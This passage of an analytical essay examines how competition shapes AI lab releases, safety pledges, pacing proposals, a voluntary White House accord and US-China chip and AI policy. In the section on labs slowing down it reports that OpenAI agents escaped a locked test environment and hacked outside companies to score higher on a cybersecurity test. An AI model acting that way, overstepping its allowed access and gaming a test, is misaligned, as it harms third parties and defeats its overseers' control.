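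The gains may still be large or become so. Workers in the survey thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. If AI learned to choose and run experiments as well as it writes code, p in the formula would approach 1 and the speed-up could grow very quickly. According to The Decoder, only computing power limits the pace of progress in the third of three scenarios that Anthropic has published. The labs are already betting on such rapid progress, but their figures don't show that they have achieved it.

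### Releases, safety tests and promises

Companies compete over products as well as research. In several cases there is good evidence, sometimes from the lab itself, that a lab changed what it did because of a rival.

OpenAI seems to have shortened safety testing of its model GPT-4o because of competition with Google. It launched the model on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) reported that executives wanted to launch ahead of Google, and that safety staff worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results. OpenAI told the Washington Post that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

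In January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". It's unclear how much OpenAI's schedule changed. Its next model, o3-mini, came out at the end of that month, but Altman had promised it before R1 appeared.

That December, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, which the Wall Street Journal and The Information reported. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants so that staff could improve ChatGPT. It released GPT-5.2 soon afterwards. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the extra effort had helped but wasn't the reason for that week's release, since the model had been in development for months.

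Rivalry has affected pay too. In June 2025, after Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo published by Wired that the company was revising their pay.

Two changes to safety policies matter more because the companies publicly cited competition as a reason. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic went further in February 2026, withdrawing its 2023 promise to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time for *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that it made little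 sense for one company to make such commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would publish more about the risks of its models and consider a delay if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

These policies follow from the belief that someone else will build the technology anyway. But they also make it easier for each company to loosen its rules, since some rival is nearly always less careful or close behind. Anthropic's condition is especially hard for outsiders to check, because the company itself would judge both its lead and the risk.

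Competition also shaped the government's safety review of AI models. In May 2026 a draft White House order would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. According to PPC Land, President Trump delayed signing it after pushback from the industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI. The version he signed allows 30 days. Fortune (2026) suggests that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry, and quotes Trump as saying he didn't want to "get in the way" of the US lead.

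Labs have occasionally slowed down, mostly because of accidents or government intervention. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That summer, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026).

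So competition does not prevent every delay, though OpenAI's pause was partial and fairly short. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about six weeks after disclosing the escape. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that a New York Times investigation later that month found that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking. That is evidence of poor safety decisions, but it doesn't establish that fear of a rival was behind them, since managers also ignore warnings when they're busy or when they disagree.

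### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison counted 1,324 soon afterwards. The signatories included Amodei, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own lab.

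Frontier lab employees wrote in an open letter that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, according to Notebookcheck's summary. They said society might then need to buy time, but "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The full text appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on thezvi.

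The tools matter because a lab that slows down needs a way to know that the others have too. Counting a rival's chips is easier than finding out whether they are being used to serve customers or run experiments. The letter therefore fits the situation in Fudenberg and Koh's model in which both sides would prefer restraint but neither trusts the other enough to begin.

The letter is fairly good evidence that its signers believe what it says, since it's unusual for more than a thousand employees, and some of their bosses, to tell a government that their industry may need slowing down. It's much weaker evidence that the companies are willing to give anything up, because signing required no sacrifice from them and committed none of them to a slower pace.

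### Amodei's waiting period

By September the calls had become more urgent. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted this within a week of GPT-6 Astra's release.

Amodei called for a slowdown that month in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others and has since begun working with outside evaluators.

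In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles:

- Labs would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the labs.
- Evaluators would work inside the labs.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The government would be able to pace the frontier, including by blocking risky training.

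The most unusual part is the speed limit, which would have a lab that had built a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting it help build the next one. If a lab made such a model every six months and stopped research during the wait, its cycle would lengthen by a third to a half. The actual delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research. It would be longest in the case Amodei worries about, in which the newest model does nearly all the work and might otherwise produce several successors during the wait.

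Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices through a "Race to the Top". For example, he says that he asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. Amodei admits that this works best for a leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, but readers have only his account of how much it changed other labs.

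The proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge is plausible for parts of the plan. Risk assessments and audits cost about the same whatever a company's size, so Anthropic could afford them much more easily than a new competitor could. Anthropic had also already adopted some of the practices it wanted the law to require.

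The charge fits the waiting period less well. The lab with the strongest model would have to wait first, while those behind it kept catching up. A startup that only built products on other companies' models would not have to wait at all. A leader trying to protect its position would be more likely to ask for rules that slowed only its followers. Still, the effect would depend heavily on who defined "much stronger", and a company that helped write the definition could gain from it.

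### The White House Accord

The US government chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. The one-page text provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

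The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
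| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every December deadline by appointing a team, signing a contract and publishing a plan. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expected it to leave the race unchanged. Its main value may be that auditors and board committees could later supply the information needed for a real agreement to slow down. Their findings might never have legal consequences, however, because the accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely.

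Signing was an easy decision for the companies because it avoided stricter rules for the time being and everyone involved accepted the same mild terms. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of whether they would slow down if doing so seriously hurt them.

### Acts that ordinary rivalry doesn't explain

When a competitor gets ahead, companies in many industries bring forward a launch, raise pay to keep their best staff or drop a side project. Ordinary competition is enough to explain OpenAI's code red and its rush to release GPT-4o, whatever the company believed about the future of work. Ordinary business reasons also explain most of the automation of coding. The tools save engineers' time and Anthropic sells them to customers, so it would have reason to use them even if it expected AI to improve only slowly.

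Commercial rivalry only partly explains the weaker safety promises. It created pressure to relax them, but Anthropic justified dropping its pledge by arguing that stopping alone would do little good while others continued. That argument makes sense only if the others are likely to build something dangerous. It is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its best models, so it deserves less weight than an act that costs the company money.

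The pacing proposals are harder to explain as ordinary business. A company that saw AI research as just another way to improve its products would have little reason to propose a legal limit on using its newest model for that research. The proposal makes sense for someone who thinks a model might soon build its successor faster than people can check it. Lobbying for advantage could explain the audits, and a wish to look responsible could explain the essays, but neither explains the waiting period nearly as well. Anthropic's decision to let evaluators in before any law required it is stronger evidence than the proposal, because it exposed the company to criticism and leaks that its rivals could avoid.

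The belief still doesn't determine what a company does. Amodei has continued to build stronger models while expecting them to automate research within a year or two, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the time its chief scientist warned that labs couldn't safely keep up the pace. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, calls for a slowdown can be sincere, but people who mostly wanted the profits could act the same way, so a public call is weaker evidence of motive than it seems.

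Money also limits how far the labs act on their forecasts. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential*, the interviewer asked Amodei whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power, given that it expected a "country of geniuses" within a few years. Amodei replied that a company that bought enough for that forecast could go bankrupt if the forecast was wrong by even a year. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but a delay is much less of a financial sacrifice when other money is available, and Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

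All of this evidence concerns AI research rather than work in general. The employees' letter, the accord and Amodei's five principles address the speed and safety of AI, and none mentions jobs. The companies' conduct suggests that at least some leaders take recursive self-improvement seriously as a near-term prospect. The main evidence on whether they also expect it to lead to near-total job automation is what they say, because most of what they have done so far could be explained without that expectation.

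## Rivalry between the United States and China

Companies often say they can't slow down because of China, and the US government describes its own AI policy as a race. The published plans of both countries focus mostly on stronger armed forces, faster growth, and wide use of existing AI, and less on building machines that do nearly all work.

### Washington's race for dominance

The main American document is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). In its introduction, three of President Trump's advisers describe the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They compare the contest to the space race and expect the winner to set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". They also promise that AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it".

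The advisers thought the main obstacle to benefiting from AI was slow adoption, especially in large organizations, and wanted American industry to develop a "try-first" culture. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as normal technology, would largely agree about the obstacle. A government that expected AI to carry out its own adoption would have less reason to worry about employers being slow to adopt it.

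Some passages of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as copied in AGORA, do anticipate automation. The Defense Department was to list its priority workflows for automation and move each one permanently to AI once AI could do it successfully. The Labor Department was to fund retraining for people who lost their jobs to AI and study a range of possible effects on work. So the administration expected some people to lose their jobs, despite what it promised in the introduction.

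Later orders continued in the same direction. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, uses AI to speed up scientific research. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected even a $120 billion-a-year program to have only a modest effect on growth. A December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that a September 2026 order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for all AI, so the term's use in recent policy documents is not evidence that officials are pursuing superintelligence.

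The clearest official call for a race to AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as AI that is as good as or better than people at every kind of thinking. The White House did not adopt that recommendation in its Action Plan eight months later.

### AI Plus and the protection of jobs

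China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. AI was to be part of the whole economy by 2035, from farming to elder care.

A 90% adoption rate is very different from automating 90% of work. Someone with an AI assistant on their phone might count as a user. If 90% of workers used AI and it saved each of them a tenth of their time, it would replace only 9% of working hours.

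The State Council wanted AI to create jobs and fill positions that were dangerous or hard to staff. To "mitigate employment impacts", it also told officials to steer innovation towards areas that create many jobs. It went further in October 2026 with guidelines that list 18 tasks in six areas, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The tasks include monitoring the risk to jobs, supporting workers who change occupation and adapting how the country distributes income. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* adds that officials should carefully manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of AI in labor-intensive industries.

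The guidelines tell officials to slow automation where it would replace the most people, which a government racing for near-total automation would be unlikely to do. China has reasons to want both automation and caution, since its working-age population is shrinking but youth unemployment was 18.9% in August 2025. The guidelines may have little effect because local officials also want fast growth, but there is some sign of enforcement. In December 2025, Beijing's labor authorities publicized a case in which arbitrators ruled that replacing a worker with AI did not by itself justify the dismissal.

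China is trying to advance AI as well as put it to use, so its strategy is not a simple contrast to an American race for AGI. The State Council also called for better AI chips, very large computing clusters and research into new kinds of model. Chinese officials want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In *China is betting on spreading AI*, the economist Choyleva (2026) argues that China is showing it can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time.

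### What Chinese AI companies say about AGI

Some leaders of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much as their American rivals do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. He thought it might be two, five or ten years away, but would come within our lifetimes.

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective. He said that wages for mental and physical work make up about half of world GDP, so AGI could affect or even replace much of that half and become the world's largest industry. Mechanize makes the same argument about the wage bill. That September, Wu called AGI a certainty and a step towards superintelligence.

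Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, made the most direct forecast of near-total automation. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, he said that AI could start taking people's jobs within five to ten years and could take over the rest of their work within ten to twenty. He was pessimistic about the effect on society and thought technology companies should warn people about it.

Expectations of near-total automation therefore extend beyond California. But Wu was speaking to investors and Alibaba sells computing power, so his forecasts have the same bias as those of American executives. Others are less confident that China can achieve near-total automation first. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less.

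### Keeping computing power from China

American policy has treated the size of the lead as important since at least September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The following month the government restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries.

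A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to end that. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned from there. Data centers that already did so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Most buyers of such chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need one, unless they belong to American companies.

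"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its maximum speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has a score of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with the same score, almost three times the limit. The rule therefore affects many training projects besides the largest ones.

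Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot might benefit from exaggerating the harm. If the forecast is right, the company could fall considerably further behind the leading developers. Suppose they advance steadily and each new Moonshot model is three months behind them when it comes out. Moonshot's best model would then be six months behind on average if it released one every six months, and nine months behind if it released one every year.

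In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

These controls show that American officials value a lead in AI, but not that they expect AI to do nearly all work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives national security as the reason for the rule, and AI that is good at hacking or guiding drones would be enough to justify it on those grounds. Policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. Someone who thought that the first country to automate all work would dominate the world permanently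 would be unlikely to let China buy the chips on those terms.

### A lead of about three months

On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated this from benchmark scores. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap depends on what the tests measure, and in October Epoch AI put downloadable models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between the two countries' best technology is probably larger than three months.

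A lead this short makes it hard to keep a large share of the wage bill. In the earlier example of success in ten years, a permanent lead was worth about $1.2 trillion today, but a three-month lead would be worth only about $27 billion. Downloadable models weaken the leader's position further, since customers who can wait three months may get something just as good without paying the lab that built it.

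People who expect recursive self-improvement can reply that a three-month lead might be enough. If automation made research ten times as fast, an American lab that reached that speed three months before a Chinese one could do two and a half years' worth of work at the old pace in that time. But the lead would still last only three months, which might be long enough to break into a rival's computers but is hardly long enough to build robots, rewrite licensing laws or reorganize most of an economy. The argument is therefore much stronger for a military advantage than for a lasting lead in automating work.

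The number of chips a country has may matter more than how early it develops a given model. A country with equally good models but a fifth of the computing power could run only about a fifth as many AI workers. Export controls could therefore slow automation in China even if its labs stayed only three months behind American ones.

The short gap also doesn't show that Chinese labs could take the lead. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that Moonshot faced allegations that it had improperly extracted capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia hardware while developing Kimi K3. This kind of extraction, called distillation, involves training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the allegations are true, Moonshot stays close partly because it has stronger American models to train on.

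### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that calling AI development a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. They argued that such talk can crowd out careful discussion of how to make AI safe and widely beneficial. It can also start a real race, in which competitors neglect safety and the winner may gain too much power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted governments and researchers to present AI as a shared project instead.

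The effect of talk depends on the kind of contest. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever a government believes about its rival. But in the earlier variant where racing alone brought 2 points instead of 4, holding back is better if the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back too. A speech that lowered each government's estimate of that likelihood from 60% to 40% would start a race that neither wanted.

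Mistaken beliefs about a rival have affected policy before. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States had been ahead.

The usual reply is that the rivalry is real and would continue even if people stopped calling it a "race". China's government announced in 2017, before Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper, that it wanted the country to be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Both countries want AI for their armed forces. American chip controls have also given China a practical reason to build its own industry. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

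The reply is convincing about trade, chips and weapons, but much less so about AGI. China's published plans contain little to suggest that its government is in a hurry to replace human labor. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that the evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence is weak. If he is right, Americans who cite such a race may be making an existing rivalry more dangerous.

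### China as an argument against rules

American companies regularly cite China when they oppose regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that a patchwork of state laws could weaken America's lead over China, and asked for relief from them. It also argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones couldn't use copyrighted works. In May Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

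The administration adopted part of this position in the Action Plan, telling agencies to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective. But it had opposed strict AI rules from its first days in office, so OpenAI's lobbying may have changed little.

Companies also cite China when they argue for rules, and though they may believe what they say, their positions mostly match their commercial interests. Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips, supports strict export controls. Nvidia, a chip seller, has argued that such controls help its Chinese competitors. In July 2026 the success of Kimi K3 started a debate in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese downloadable models, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). A ban would protect American labs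 from cheap competition, whether or not it improved security.

### Limited cooperation

The two governments have cooperated a little on the dangers of AI. Both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and their officials discussed the subject in Geneva the following May. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much by agreeing to this, but it shows that they can agree on a limit when both fear the same accident.

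The two governments disagree on who should set international rules for AI. The State Council wants the United Nations to be the main forum and describes AI as an "international public good". The White House wants to counter Chinese influence in such bodies and to have allies build on American technology. Each position favors the country that holds it, since China has many supporters at the United Nations and American companies lead the market. Yu reported that the dispute over Moonshot made cooperation harder in the summer of 2026. The two governments also have not agreed on a way to monitor each other's AI development, which any agreement to slow it down would need.

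### Policy texts and private beliefs

Government plans are weak evidence of what leaders believe about the future of work. An American president who privately expected AI to replace most workers would still have good reason to promise voters that it wouldn't. Departments also add their own priorities, so a passage on retraining may reflect what the Labor Department wanted rather than a White House forecast. But American officials testify before Congress, leak to reporters and write memoirs, and companies and courts challenge their decisions in public, so outsiders can often see where a policy came from and who opposed it.

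China offers far fewer such checks. The State Council addressed AI Plus to provincial governments and ministries as an instruction to carry out a policy already settled by leaders. The published text might look the same even if some leaders had argued for a secret AGI program or dismissed AGI as American hype. Censorship also makes it risky to treat silence as disagreement, and company founders have reason to choose words that officials will like. China's plans are therefore good evidence of what its leaders want local officials to do about AI, but they don't rule out a race for AGI that those leaders prefer to keep secret.
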